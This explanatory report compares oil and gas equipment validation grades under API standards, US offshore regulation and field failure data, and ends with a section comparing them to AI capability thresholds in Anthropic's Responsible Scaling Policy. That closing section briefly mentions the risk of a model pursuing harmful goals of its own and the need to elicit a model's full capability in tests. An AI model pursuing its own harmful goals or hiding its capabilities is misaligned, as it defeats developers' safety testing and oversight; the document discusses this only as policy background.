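| Material class | Hydrogen sulfide | Carbon dioxide | Methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BB | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| CC | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| DD, EE | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| FF, HH | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The DD mixture exposes a seal to hydrogen sulfide but very little carbon dioxide, so API does not accept a DD pass for class CC, even though C comes before D. As with packer grades V2 and V3, passing either test does not qualify equipment for the other.

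The exposure test covers only the seal. The PR2 sequence does not require opening and closing the valve 160 times with hydrogen sulfide inside, which would endanger laboratory staff. A buyer therefore has to assume that if the seal survives the chemicals and the valve design survives the cycles, the seal will also survive both together.

### The grades for subsurface safety valves

A different standard, API 14A, covers the valve inside the tubing, which has to close if the wellhead fails. *API 14A 12th Edition Overview* (Bane, 2015), a presentation by a Baker Hughes engineer, explains that the standard used to sort these valves into four classes of service. In 2015 API replaced Classes 1 and 2 with validation grades and moved Classes 3 and 4 into the section on materials. This separated test severity from choice of material, as API 6A already did.

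As in the packer standard, a lower number means a harder test:

| Grade | Main tests |
|---|---|
| V3 | Flow of gas and water, leaks of liquid and nitrogen, opening against pressure, temperature cycle |
| V2 | Adds flow of sand slurry, with repeated nitrogen leak tests |
| V1 | Adds at least 500 operating cycles, endurance of the pressure-equalising mechanism, and a rated performance envelope |
| V1-H | Adds operation under combined loads and a test of the moving seals |

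For V3, the laboratory checks the valve for nitrogen leaks, tests its operating pressure, and runs water through it, then repeats these three steps four times. The valve must also open with pressure trapped beneath its flap. Some valves have a small passage that equalizes the pressure on both sides of the flap before it moves. For those valves, V3 includes a test of the passage, and V1 includes a later test of its durability.

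V2 starts with the first 15 steps of the V3 sequence. The laboratory then pumps slurry, a liquid carrying sand, through the valve and tests it again for leaks with nitrogen. It repeats that pair of tests six times. Sand can scour the surfaces the flap seals against, and the repeated leak tests show whether the damage is becoming serious.

To validate a valve to V1, the manufacturer starts with one that already has V2 validation. For V1-H, it starts with one that has V1 validation. The grades therefore build on each other more neatly than the packer grades do. A buyer who orders V2 and receives V1 gets a valve that has been through the sand test as well as the 500 cycles.

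Grade V1-H is compulsory for high-pressure, high-temperature (HPHT) valves. After the combined-load test, inspectors must check all the critically stressed parts for damage, using nondestructive methods. Because wells have different needs, API also describes tests that a buyer can request in addition to a grade. Those in API's *Subsurface Safety Valve and Annular Safety Valve Equipment* (2024), the thirteenth edition of 14A, include a longer sand test and one in which the valve slams shut on flowing gas. A buyer cannot tell from the grade alone whether a valve has undergone either test.

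The 2024 edition retains grades V1, V2 and V3 and also has V1-R, V2-R and V3-R, which use the same suffix as the new grades in the packer standard. It is the first edition to cover annular safety valves, which, according to API, operators often use alongside the valve in the tubing. API published an addendum in 2025.

These tests are short compared with the life of a well. V3-R and V2-R together take about two weeks, according to Southwest Research Institute's *API Safety Valve Validation Testing*.

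### Sand in surface valves

Surface and subsea safety valves also have to cope with sand, and API has a separate standard for them, 6AV1. An early edition of 6AV1 also had levels called PR1 and PR2, but they meant standard service and sandy service. A valve could therefore be "PR2" under 6A because of its 160 cycles or "PR2" under 6AV1 because of sand. Subsea equipment has a third version of PR2. According to Kunkel's report of Daglio's talk, it requires twice as many cycles as 6A, some of them possibly in a pressure chamber that simulates deep water.

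The sandy-service grades are now called Class II and Class III. In API's *Validation of Safety and Shutdown Valves for Sandy Service*, Class II covers the parts that close the bore, such as the gate and seat. Class III adds the bonnet assembly and the stem seals, where a leak would reach the open air. A valve that passes Class III also qualifies for Class II, within limits on size and rating. The fourth edition (2025) keeps both classes. In 2018, API deleted the annex on safety valves from 6A and referred readers to 6AV1 instead.

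A 6AV1 test takes Southwest Research Institute about a week. The third edition of API 6AV1 does not present its tests as replicas of real well conditions. It also excludes the actuator, the device that opens the valve and lets it close when the power fails. A Class III pass is good evidence that the gate, seat and stem seals can withstand sand. The valve's ability to close by itself in an emergency also depends on the actuator, which needs separate tests under API 6A.

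## Who decides which grade a well needs?

The company that operates the well chooses most of these labels, since it knows the most about the well. It tells the supplier which pressures, temperatures and fluids to expect and which grades it wants. The supplier then has to show that its product meets those grades. A regulator may also set a minimum.

The 2021 packer standard has one chapter for the buyer and one for the supplier. In the functional specification, the buyer describes the well and states the validation grade and quality level. In the technical specification, the supplier responds with a design, the checks on it and the validation tests. API lets the buyer and supplier agree on other equipment, particularly where the technology is new.

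### The buyer's forms

An annex to the 2004 edition of API 6A contains data sheets for the buyer to fill in. API says their first purpose is to "assist the purchaser in deciding what he wants". The general sheet has blanks for the highest operating pressure, the lowest air temperature, the highest fluid temperature, and the amounts of carbon dioxide, hydrogen sulfide and chlorides in the fluid. It also has a line for later work that could change these figures. For example, if the buyer expects to pump acid into the well in ten years, the valve it buys today may have to withstand that acid.

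Each main component has its own sheet, usually with blanks for the PSL (manufacturing quality) and the PR level (severity of the design test). On most sheets, the buyer can also ask for a witness and specify who should attend and what they should see.

The buyer should also state whether API's annex of design tests applies. Until the 2018 edition, a valve's marking did not have to show whether the design had passed those tests. Designs that pass can now carry the mark PR2F, according to the *Purchasing Guide for Wellhead & Tree Equipment* (2020), which the Canadian manufacturer Stream-Flo wrote for its customers.

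### A decision tree for quality

API recommends that buyers choose the PSL through a quantitative risk analysis. The buyer lists the accidents that could happen, then estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it would do to people, the environment and property.

The same annex has a decision tree, which is much quicker to use. It gives a recommended minimum PSL for the primary parts of the wellhead, which include the lower master valve, the lowest valve on the christmas tree. Other parts may have a lower PSL. For the six pressure ratings that API allows, the 2004 tree comes to this:

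| Pressure rating | Hydrogen sulfide | Gas well | Other well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 or 20,000 psi | High | PSL 3G | PSL 3G |
| 15,000 or 20,000 psi | Not high | PSL 3G | PSL 3 |
| 10,000 psi | High | PSL 3G | PSL 2 |
| 10,000 psi | Not high | PSL 3 | PSL 2 |
| 5,000 psi or less | High | PSL 3 | PSL 2 |
| 5,000 psi or less | Sour, but not high | PSL 2 | PSL 1 |
| 5,000 psi or less | Not sour | PSL 1 | PSL 1 |

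PSL 3G adds gas tests to PSL 3. A well is sour if the partial pressure of hydrogen sulfide, its share of the total pressure, reaches a set minimum. *Tubing and wellhead equipment*, a section of the online US federal regulations (eCFR), sets that minimum at 0.05 psi for offshore wells. If a gas at 5,000 psi contains 1 percent hydrogen sulfide, the partial pressure is 50 psi, a thousand times the minimum.

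"High" means a leak could produce 70 parts per million (ppm) of hydrogen sulfide in the air. According to API, people cannot smell the gas above that concentration, so they would lose their most obvious warning. Instead of using this threshold, the buyer can calculate how far a dangerous concentration would spread.

Unlike a risk analysis, the tree does not account for how likely a leak is. It also covers only the PSL. The annex has no tree for the PR level, so the buyer has to decide separately how severe the design test should be.

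### How far would the gas spread?

The distance is called the radius of exposure. API takes the formula from a rule of the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in that state. The distance in feet at which the air would contain 100 ppm of hydrogen sulfide is

radius = (1.589 × *h* × *q*)^0.6258

where *h* is the fraction of the escaping gas that is hydrogen sulfide and *q* is the largest flow that could escape, in cubic feet a day. For 500 ppm, a far more dangerous concentration, 0.4546 replaces 1.589.

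Suppose a well could release 10 million cubic feet of gas a day, of which 1 percent is hydrogen sulfide. Then *h* is 0.01, and *h* × *q* is 100,000 cubic feet of hydrogen sulfide a day. The two distances are

100 ppm: (1.589 × 100,000)^0.6258 = 158,900^0.6258 ≈ 1,800 feet

500 ppm: (0.4546 × 100,000)^0.6258 = 45,460^0.6258 ≈ 820 feet.

Hydrogen sulfide counts as high if the 100 ppm radius is more than 50 feet, so this well is far over the limit.

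The radius can also determine whether the well counts as close to people. Buyers used to working with these distances may replace the question "Is it a gas well?" in the tree with "Is it in close proximity?" The answer is yes if the 100 ppm radius exceeds 50 feet and includes any part of a public area, such as a school, a home or a park. Public roads count only if they are within the 500 ppm radius, so a road 700 feet from this well would count, but one 1,000 feet away would not. Some wells count as close whatever the radius, such as those within 350 feet of a home or close to a source of drinking water.

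Now suppose the well has 10,000 psi equipment and the only public place nearby is a school 1,500 feet away. The school is inside the 1,800-foot radius, so the recommended level is PSL 3G. If only half as much gas could escape, the 100 ppm radius would shrink to about 1,170 feet, leaving the school outside it, and the recommended level would fall to PSL 2. The pressure and gas composition are the same in both cases, so the higher level is due entirely to the number of people a leak could reach.

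The buyer may not know how much gas could escape from an undrilled well. For a new well in a developed area, API bases the estimate on the flow from neighbouring wells or the average for the field, whichever is larger. If the flow from neighbouring wells is unknown but hydrogen sulfide is likely, the buyer may assume a 100 ppm radius of 3,000 feet. Better data could therefore justify a lower PSL. For instance, a school 2,500 feet from the example well would be inside the assumed radius but outside the calculated one.

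### When do the high-pressure rules apply?

Extra rules apply to high-pressure, high-temperature (HPHT) equipment. API's protocol for testing this equipment applies when a well needs equipment rated above 15,000 psi or above 350°F, so a packer rated for 5,000 psi and 400°F would count.

API's limits are higher than Ruddock's limits of 10,000 psi and 300°F. A packer rated for 12,000 psi and 325°F is HPHT equipment by Ruddock's definition but not by API's. A buyer should therefore check which limits the supplier is using before ordering an "HPHT packer".

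The protocol covers design analysis, physical tests, choice of materials and manufacturing control. API 6A has no pressure rating between 15,000 and 20,000 psi, so a wellhead valve that exceeds the pressure limit has to be rated for 20,000 psi.

### How a voluntary standard becomes law

API's standards are voluntary, but the US offshore regulator, BSEE, can make them compulsory through incorporation by reference. BSEE's regulations cite a standard by title, edition and date, without reprinting the text, and companies must then comply with it as they would with any other regulation.

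Only the cited edition is binding. As BSEE (2026) explains in a rule that took effect on August 10, 2026, a newer edition has no legal force until BSEE adopts it through another published rule. If new editions became law automatically, API could change the regulations without the public having a chance to comment.

That rule updated 40 standards and added 23. It replaced the 2010 edition of API 6A with the 2018 edition, which by then was more than seven years old. BSEE (2023) appears to have proposed the changes in November 2023, so the rulemaking alone took about two and a half years. For the equipment in this comparison, the binding editions since August 2026 are:

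| Equipment | Binding edition | API's latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| Wellheads and trees (6A) | 21st, 2018, with addenda to 2022 | 21st, 2018, with a 2024 addendum |
| Safety valves in sandy service (6AV1) | Third, 2018 | Fourth, 2025 |
| Packers and bridge plugs (11D1) | Third, 2015, with 2019 corrections | Fourth, 2021 |
| Subsurface safety valves (14A) | 11th, 2005 | 13th, 2024 |

The edition of 14A that is binding under US law dates from before 2015, when API introduced validation grades for subsurface safety valves. The law therefore still relies on the old classes of service, although manufacturers have had the V grades for more than a decade. The binding edition of the packer standard lacks the requirements that API added in 2021 for low-temperature ratings and test reports.

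Companies and trade groups asked BSEE to adopt newer editions of 11D1 and 14A. BSEE declined because it had not included these editions in its proposal, so the public had not had a chance to comment on them. It said it would consider them for a future rule. Commenters also asked for yearly updates, but BSEE would not commit to a schedule.

The delay may have little effect on what companies buy. BSEE says the industry already uses the standards, so it expects the 2026 rule to add no costs. For years, companies had asked BSEE for permission to use a 2014 standard for offshore platforms that became binding only in 2026. But a company that prefers an older edition can keep using it as long as the regulations cite it.

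BSEE also has to decide which standard applies when two overlap. Commenters wanted BSEE to stop citing API 6A in a section on underwater safety valves because the newer subsea standard, 17D, also covers them. BSEE refused because it considers 17D's requirements for these valves less stringent than 6A's.

### What happens to older equipment?

BSEE generally does not make companies replace equipment that met the rules when they installed it. Under eCFR's *Requirements for SPPE*, the regulation on safety and pollution prevention equipment, a company may keep an uncertified safety valve in service until it needs welding or off-site repair. The company must then replace it with a certified valve.

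BSEE made no such exception for stored packers and bridge plugs that would serve as barriers. Its answer is undated, but an archived copy shows it existed by December 2016. A packer that a company pulls out of a well and reinstalls must also comply with 11D1.

This is strict on companies with large stocks of packers, but it makes sense to treat stored and installed equipment differently. Replacing an installed packer is expensive and risky, while a stored one can still be tested, sold for another use or scrapped.

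In other cases BSEE has given companies time to adjust. The 2026 rule introduced a new standard for calculating quantities of oil, and BSEE accepted that suitable equipment was in short supply. Existing measurement systems that cannot comply have until August 2031.

### Who checks the supplier?

The strictest checks are for safety valves. US regulations require an independent agency licensed by API to test the design according to API's standard. If the manufacturer changes the design, the valve must be tested again. If the operator moves a valve to another location, a qualified third party must certify that it will work in the new conditions.

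Some of this evidence goes to the buyer. Under the 2004 edition of API 6A, a surface or subsea safety valve comes with a shipping report that has spaces for the test agency's name and test report number. The buyer can use these details to confirm the result with the agency.

The regulations require packers to comply with 11D1 but do not require an independent laboratory. They require ordinary wellhead valves to be designed and tested to API 6A or 17D but do not specify who should do the testing. The buyer may therefore have to rely on the manufacturer's test reports, unless the order requires a witness or an outside laboratory.

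API's licensing programme provides a more general check, in which API audits a manufacturer's factories and quality management system before licensing the company to use the monogram. API holds the manufacturer "solely responsible" for compliance and does not guarantee that marked products conform to the standard, although Stream-Flo tells customers that the monogram is their assurance that the company complies with all applicable API requirements. An audit can show that a factory has a sound system for testing designs and keeping records, but the auditors do not repeat the test on each design.

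### Could a buyer choose too low a grade?

Harder tests and closer inspection cost money, which gives buyers a reason to choose a low grade. But if a packer fails, the operator loses production and has to pay for the repair, which can cost far more than the packer. For failures that mainly hurt the operator, it seems reasonable to let the operator decide how much testing to pay for.

This argument is weaker when a failure would hurt other people. The families at the school in the example did not choose the valve and saved nothing on its price. An operator that plans to sell the well in a few years also has less reason to pay for equipment that will last for decades.

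The minimum PSLs in the 2018 edition of API 6A limit the buyer's freedom to some extent. Stream-Flo's guide lists them:

| Material class | Up to 5,000 psi | 10,000 psi | 15,000 psi | 20,000 psi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BB, CC | PSL 1 | PSL 2 | PSL 2 | PSL 3 |
| DD, EE, FF (sour wells) | PSL 1 | PSL 2 | PSL 3 | PSL 3 |
| HH, ZZ (sour wells) | PSL 3 | PSL 3 | PSL 3 | PSL 4 |

But these minimums do not depend on how much gas could escape or who lives nearby. For the well near the school, a buyer who chose class DD, EE or FF could order PSL 2 and still comply with API 6A, although the 2004 tree recommends PSL 3G. The updated tree in the 2018 edition is still only guidance.

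The decision tree also lets a buyer use either the gas-well question or the proximity question, and the two can give different answers. A remote 10,000 psi gas well with high hydrogen sulfide needs PSL 3G under the gas-well question but only PSL 2 under the proximity question. For an oil well near a school, the proximity question gives the stricter answer. API offers the proximity question to users who are "accustomed to" it, but a buyer could work out both answers and pick the cheaper grade. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the stricter one.

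US offshore rules restrict the buyer's choice in some ways. The pressure rating of the wellhead and tree must be higher than the maximum pressure the operator expects at the surface, so a well that could reach exactly 10,000 psi needs 15,000 psi equipment. The rules also require the uppermost permanent packer to comply with 11D1, but eCFR lists no minimum validation grade for it. An operator could therefore choose V6, the lowest grade, for which the supplier defines the test.

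## What does passing a grade prove?

A PR2 pass proves that one valve passed API 6A's tests once. The manufacturer relies on that result to sell many other valves, some in sizes and pressure ratings that no laboratory has tested. Scaling rules in an annex to the 2004 edition set out what else a single test qualifies.

### From one valve to a family

Scaling applies only within a product family. API requires members of a family to share the same design principles in layout and operation, and to have stress limits based on the same criteria. Two gate valves could belong to one family if they seal the same way and their designers kept the stress in the steel of both below, say, two-thirds of the level at which it would deform permanently. A gate valve could not be in the same family as a valve that closes by turning a ball, because the two work differently.

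Within a family, a pass carries over like this:

| Property of the tested valve | What the pass also covers |
|---|---|
| Pressure rating | Any lower rating |
| Size | The next standard size up and the next one down |
| Temperature range | Any temperature class that lies entirely inside it |
| Gas mixture used on the seals | Material classes whose mixture has no more hydrogen sulfide and no more carbon dioxide |
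| PSL (manufacturing quality) | Any PSL |

Suppose a 3 1/16-inch gate valve rated for 10,000 psi passes the PR2 test in temperature class U. The manufacturer can then also sell the same family's 2 9/16-inch and 4 1/16-inch valves as PR2, and can offer all three sizes at 10,000, 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 psi, so one test qualifies up to 12 combinations of size and pressure. The test also covers class V (35°F to 250°F), which falls inside class U, but not class K, which goes down to −75°F.

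The 4 1/16-inch valve's bore has 76 percent more area than that of the valve in the laboratory, so at 10,000 psi the well pushes on its gate with about 130,000 lbf instead of 74,000. But steel breaks because of stress, which is force divided by the area that carries it. If the designers enlarge every part in the same proportion, the seat that supports the gate also gains 76 percent in area, and the stress stays the same. The stress in the valve's round body also stays the same, because it depends on the pressure and the ratio of wall thickness to bore. This is why the family rule requires common stress criteria.

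A scratch or a grain of sand is the same size in a large valve as in a small one, and thick steel is harder to heat-treat evenly than thin steel. That is probably why API applies a test result only to valves within one size of the one tested. These steps are uneven because they follow the industry's list of standard sizes. Going from 5 1/8 to 7 1/16 inches increases the area of the bore by 90 percent, while going from 18 3/4 to 20 3/4 inches increases it by only 22 percent.

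A manufacturer that tests two sizes also qualifies every size between them. Tests at 3 1/16 and 11 inches would cover eight sizes, from 2 9/16 to 13 5/8 inches, a range that extends past both tested sizes. Qualifying the sizes between the two tests is safer than qualifying those outside them, because a weakness that gets worse with size should show up in the larger specimen, and one that gets worse as valves shrink should show up in the smaller. For the sizes in between, the tests would miss only a weakness that peaks there.

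The pressure rule can leave a valve untested at low pressure. PR2 sets its low-pressure holds as a percentage of the rating, so the 10,000 psi valve never has to hold at less than 500 psi. A 5,000 psi valve tested directly would have to hold at 250 to 500 psi, but one that qualifies by scaling doesn't have to be tested in that range.

### When does a change need a new test?

Manufacturers often alter their products, to cut costs or because a supplier has stopped making a part. Under the 2004 rules, a "substantive" change creates a new design, which needs its own test. API defines a substantive change as one, identified by the manufacturer, that affects how the product performs in its intended service. It may involve fit, form, function or material.

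The rules are less strict for changes of material. A manufacturer can switch to a different steel or rubber without a new test if it can otherwise show that the material is suitable. But if it redesigns the seal, it has to repeat the exposure to well fluids. A test on a hand-operated valve can also cover a version with an actuator if the manufacturer separately tests whatever differs, such as the stem seal or the speed of closing.

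The company that would pay for a new test decides whether a change is large enough to need one. The main safeguard is the file it must keep on each test. The file includes detailed drawings, the actual dimensions of the sealing surfaces, the compound and batch number of the rubber, and a list of the other models the test qualified. A buyer who is allowed to see the file can compare the tested valve with the one on offer.

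The specimen tested may also perform slightly better than other units of the same design. Its dimensions must fall within the tolerances for normal production, but API only recommends that the manufacturer consider the worst combination of tolerances. A valve with its gate and seat near the ideal dimensions could pass even though one at the edge of the permitted range might have leaked.

The packer standard has its own clauses on design changes and scaling, in API's 2021 edition.

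### Could statistics justify testing one specimen?

Suppose every valve of a certain design has the same probability, *p*, of failing the test. The probability that *n* valves all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, statisticians often set this probability at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This value of *p* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

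| Valves tested, all passing | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Testing a single valve gives an almost useless bound on the design's failure rate. A design that would fail in 19 valves out of 20 still has a one-in-20 chance of passing. Opening and closing the same valve 200 times does not improve the bound, because the repetitions show how one valve wears, not how much valves differ from each other.

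Testing 59 subsurface safety valves would bring the bound down to 5 percent. At about two weeks per valve for the V3-R and V2-R tests, this would occupy one test rig for more than two years. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the US Gulf has averaged about 12 new subsea wells a year over three decades, so the tests would use up about as many valves as those wells need in five years. Even then, the bound would apply only to failures in the test itself. It would also require valves picked at random from the production line, which prototypes are not.

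Engineers' confidence in a type test therefore comes mostly from what they already know. They know that valves usually fail because steel yields, rubber extrudes, or sand scours the seat, and they can calculate how close each part is to its limit. Suppose the calculations for a 10,000 psi valve show that its body would start to yield at 18,000 psi, and the specimen holds 10,000 psi without measurable deformation. Another valve of the same dimensions would yield at its rated pressure only if its steel were more than 40 percent weaker. The factory's material checks and the pressure test on every unit should both catch that.

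In this argument, the test is mainly meant to confirm the calculation, and one specimen can do that quite well. The calculation then covers the other valves, as long as the factory keeps making them the same way, but only for the kinds of failure the engineers thought of.

### The bolts that broke

Bolts on blowout preventers broke in a way their makers had not properly guarded against. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves that sits on the wellhead during drilling. It can seal the well around the drill pipe, or cut the pipe and close the hole. On a floating rig, a long pipe called the riser connects the top of the stack to the rig.

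In December 2012, bolts failed on the drillship *Discoverer India* in the Gulf, and the upper section of its blowout preventer separated from the rest. BSEE's *Subsea Bolt Failures* reports that more than 400 barrels of drilling fluid spilled into the sea. The bolts failed because of hydrogen embrittlement. Hydrogen atoms can enter steel during electroplating or in seawater and make hard steel brittle, so a bolt may crack under a load it has carried for some time.

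BSEE (2014) investigated whether this was an industry-wide problem. Its team visited drilling contractors and equipment manufacturers, met three oil companies and reviewed similar incidents. GE, which made the connector, sent out replacements for all known connectors of that model, and customers replaced more than 10,000 bolts. BSEE found that the plating on the bolts did not follow the latest edition of the relevant coating standard, and that the industry's standards did not deal adequately with subsea bolts.

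The problem dated back to at least 2003, when bolts and nuts securing a drilling riser failed and the riser separated, in an incident that BSEE considered similar. A table in the National Academies' *High-Performance Bolting Technology for Offshore Oil and Natural Gas Operations* (2018) lists four more of the same contractor's rigs on which nuts broke in the same brittle way that year. The same laboratory analysed the failures from 2003, 2012 and 2013.

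BSEE (2017) looked at bolts from shear rams, the part of the preventer that cuts the pipe. After plating, a factory bakes bolts to drive out hydrogen, but the specification for these bolts called for three hours or less, which was too short. A factory that followed the specification would still have produced bad bolts, and inspectors checking them against the drawings would have passed them. The manufacturer raised the baking time to at least eight hours. It also lowered the required strength of the steel from 167,000 to 130,000 psi, because softer steel resists hydrogen cracking better.

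A short strength test would have ranked these bolts in the wrong order, because the stronger ones would have held more load in the laboratory but been more likely to crack at sea. Repeating the test on 59 bolts would not have corrected the ranking, since the cracks need time and hydrogen to form. The useful evidence was the hardness of the steel and the length of the bake.

### How do safety valves fail in service?

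The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 309 failures of subsurface safety valves over six years, or roughly one a year for every hundred valves.

Operators normally test these valves every six months. Routine tests or government inspections found all but five of the failures since 2017. If faults appear at random between tests, each one stays hidden for three months on average, so at any moment about one valve in 400 has an undetected fault. Many of the faulty valves would still close, perhaps with a leak. This figure could not have come from a type test, because it depends on the failure rate in real wells and on how often operators test the valves.

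The bureau's data don't show which of these failures happened within the conditions the laboratory had tested, because operators report a valve's pressure and temperature ratings but not the conditions it was under when it failed. The reported causes give a partial answer.

Some failures do point to the design. The seals that failed in nitrogen-charged valves have to hold nitrogen for more than 20 years while parts move against them. One manufacturer told the bureau that this is difficult. A two-week test can show little about whether a seal will last that long. Design issues contributed to about 12 percent of the failures for which operators listed contributing factors.

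Deposits from the well fluid were a more common factor. Scale (the mineral crust that also forms in kettles), paraffin wax and other debris each contributed to more than 20 percent of those failures. These deposits can stick to the flap or the tube that moves it. The main tests in API's V grades use water, nitrogen and sand slurry, so a valve can get a high grade without being exposed to wax or scale.

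Other failures came from how crews operated the valve. API requires these valves to have a design life of at least 500 cycles, and a valve that closes twice a year would take 250 years to reach that number. But one manufacturer told the bureau that if the hydraulic pressure is too low to hold the valve fully open, the seals can chatter back and forth and use up those cycles much sooner.

In a few cases, nothing was wrong with the valve. Dust from sandblasting set off a smoke detector and triggered an emergency shutdown, and three safety valves failed to close because of a fault in the platform's shutdown system. A validation grade covers only the valve, so it could not have revealed that fault.

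About a third of the failures have no known root cause, because operators rarely pull a valve out to examine it. The stated causes are sometimes doubtful too. These valves are supposed to last as long as the well, but operators blamed "wear and tear" for 11 of the 29 failures in valves recorded as less than five years old. The bureau suspects that some of the original valves were much older.

Records of this kind can improve designs. The Norwegian research group SINTEF has collected failure reports on subsurface safety valves since 1983. *Downhole database analysis improves safety valve performance* (1997), an article in the trade magazine *Offshore*, reports that the average time to failure rose over the database's first four phases and attributes much of the increase to the database. This improvement came long before API introduced validation grades for these valves, so the grades did not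 contribute to it.

According to Offshore's *Understanding performance of TRSSVs is important to cost-effective risk management*, some operators add tests to those in API 14A, either to allow for unusual well conditions or to check for a specific fault they have already had in the field.

### What goes wrong with blowout preventers?

The US government has much more data on blowout preventers and related equipment. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) covers 5,562 failures in the Gulf from 2017 to 2023. Crews found about 86 percent of them during maintenance, inspection or testing, when the equipment was not protecting a well. Only two of the failures released more than a barrel of well fluid into the sea.

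For subsea systems, operators gave these root causes:

| Reported root cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wear and tear | 46.4% |
| Design | 14.9% |
| Maintenance error | 12.4% |
| Procedural error | 10.0% |
| Manufacturing quality | 7.4% |
| Documentation error | 2.1% |
| Other or not determined | 6.7% |

If we take the reported causes at face value, mistakes in maintenance, procedures and documents account for nearly a quarter of the failures, and faulty manufacture accounts for another 7 percent. A better type test would have prevented few of these, but it might have helped with the 15 percent that operators attributed to design.

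Wear and tear is the largest category and the least informative, because operators often report it without adequate support, such as the part's age and expected life, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Its share fell from 58 percent in 2017 to 35 percent in 2023, which may partly reflect more careful reporting. The bureau attributes some of the wear to well fluids, which vary far more than the conditions in a manufacturer's controlled tests. If that is right, some of these failures were also caused by conditions that no test covered.

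One of the two larger spills shows how quickly a design fault can appear in ordinary use. In 2023, a rig was turning to a new heading when a seal in its riser began to leak. The backup seal failed within five minutes, and 48 barrels of fluid escaped before the crew stopped the flow. The seal was three months old. A seal on another rig had the same design fault and leaked after six months, also during a turn. The manufacturer has since redesigned the seal.

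When crews install this equipment, they test the stack on deck, again on the way down and once more on the seabed, rather than relying on earlier passes. The seabed test is the first chance to check the complete assembly at its working depth. From 2017 to 2023, rigs lowered a subsea stack 1,240 times, and 107 times the crew had to bring it back up because a part had failed before the stack went into service. Of the 1,107 stacks that went into service, 48 later needed an unplanned trip to the surface.

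### Do higher grades fail less often?

None of these studies compares failure rates between validation grades. The bureau groups its data on subsurface safety valves by type of mechanism and its statistics on blowout preventers by component. There is good evidence that a V1 valve has passed harder tests than a V3 valve, but these studies offer no direct evidence that it fails less often in a well.

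Many of the valves in the Gulf are probably too old to have a V grade. For the newer ones, a simple count of failures by grade could mislead, because buyers tend to order higher grades for harsher wells. In 2024, deepwater wells made up 24 percent of active wells in the Gulf but had 38 percent of the safety valve failures. If the valves in those wells had the highest grades, those grades would appear to be the least reliable.

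A fair comparison would need a great many valves of each grade in similar wells. Suppose V3 valves fail at a rate of 1 percent a year and V1 valves at half that rate. Over five years, 500 valves of each grade would produce about 25 V3 failures and 12 or 13 V1 failures. If the two grades were equally reliable, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20. With a dozen new subsea wells a year in the Gulf and one valve per well, installing all 1,000 valves would take more than 80 years.

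## What do AI capability levels trigger?

API's decision tree gives a recommended quality level for a well's equipment based on the dangers of the well. AI developers use capability thresholds in a similar way. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If it can, they add safeguards.

A buyer can tell from a packer's grade, such as V3, which test the packer passed. AI capability thresholds usually aren't tied to a particular test, so two developers can announce that their models have reached nearly the same threshold after running quite different tests.

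Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy has the longest record, much of which concerns how hard it is to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Anthropic's first safety levels

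Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). As Anthropic (2026) explains in a review of the policy, it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell which safeguards those models would need.

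Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model reached another threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It then needed ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

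The 2023 policy was closer to a test standard. It set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. It also required a model to be far enough below the threshold that scaling it up sixfold should not take it across. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped both figures in October 2024 because specific methods went out of date and nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required evaluators to make a case that the model was far enough from each threshold.

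Anthropic had found the fixed rules hard to follow. In the first year, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The fixed rules did at least let outsiders compare what it did with what it had promised.

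Under the 2025 policy, testing had up to three stages. Anthropic began with a quick assessment. It carried out a fuller one if the model had at least four times the effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and training efficiency) of the last fully tested model, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. If the fuller assessment could not show that the model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed it. The company then had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and test the model again to check that it did not need ASL-4.

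In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy put the burden of proof on the developer, so this uncertainty was reason enough to apply the protections. Packer buyers do much the same when they treat a V6 packer with no test report as unproven.

Anthropic had prepared these safeguards in advance. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on them because it expected upcoming models to come closer to the threshold. In March 2025, however, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised the company for changing its original promise. One reader was unsure how a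 model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was only treating as if it had.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026, the thresholds for automated research were causing the same problem. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that this was increasingly difficult to determine and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

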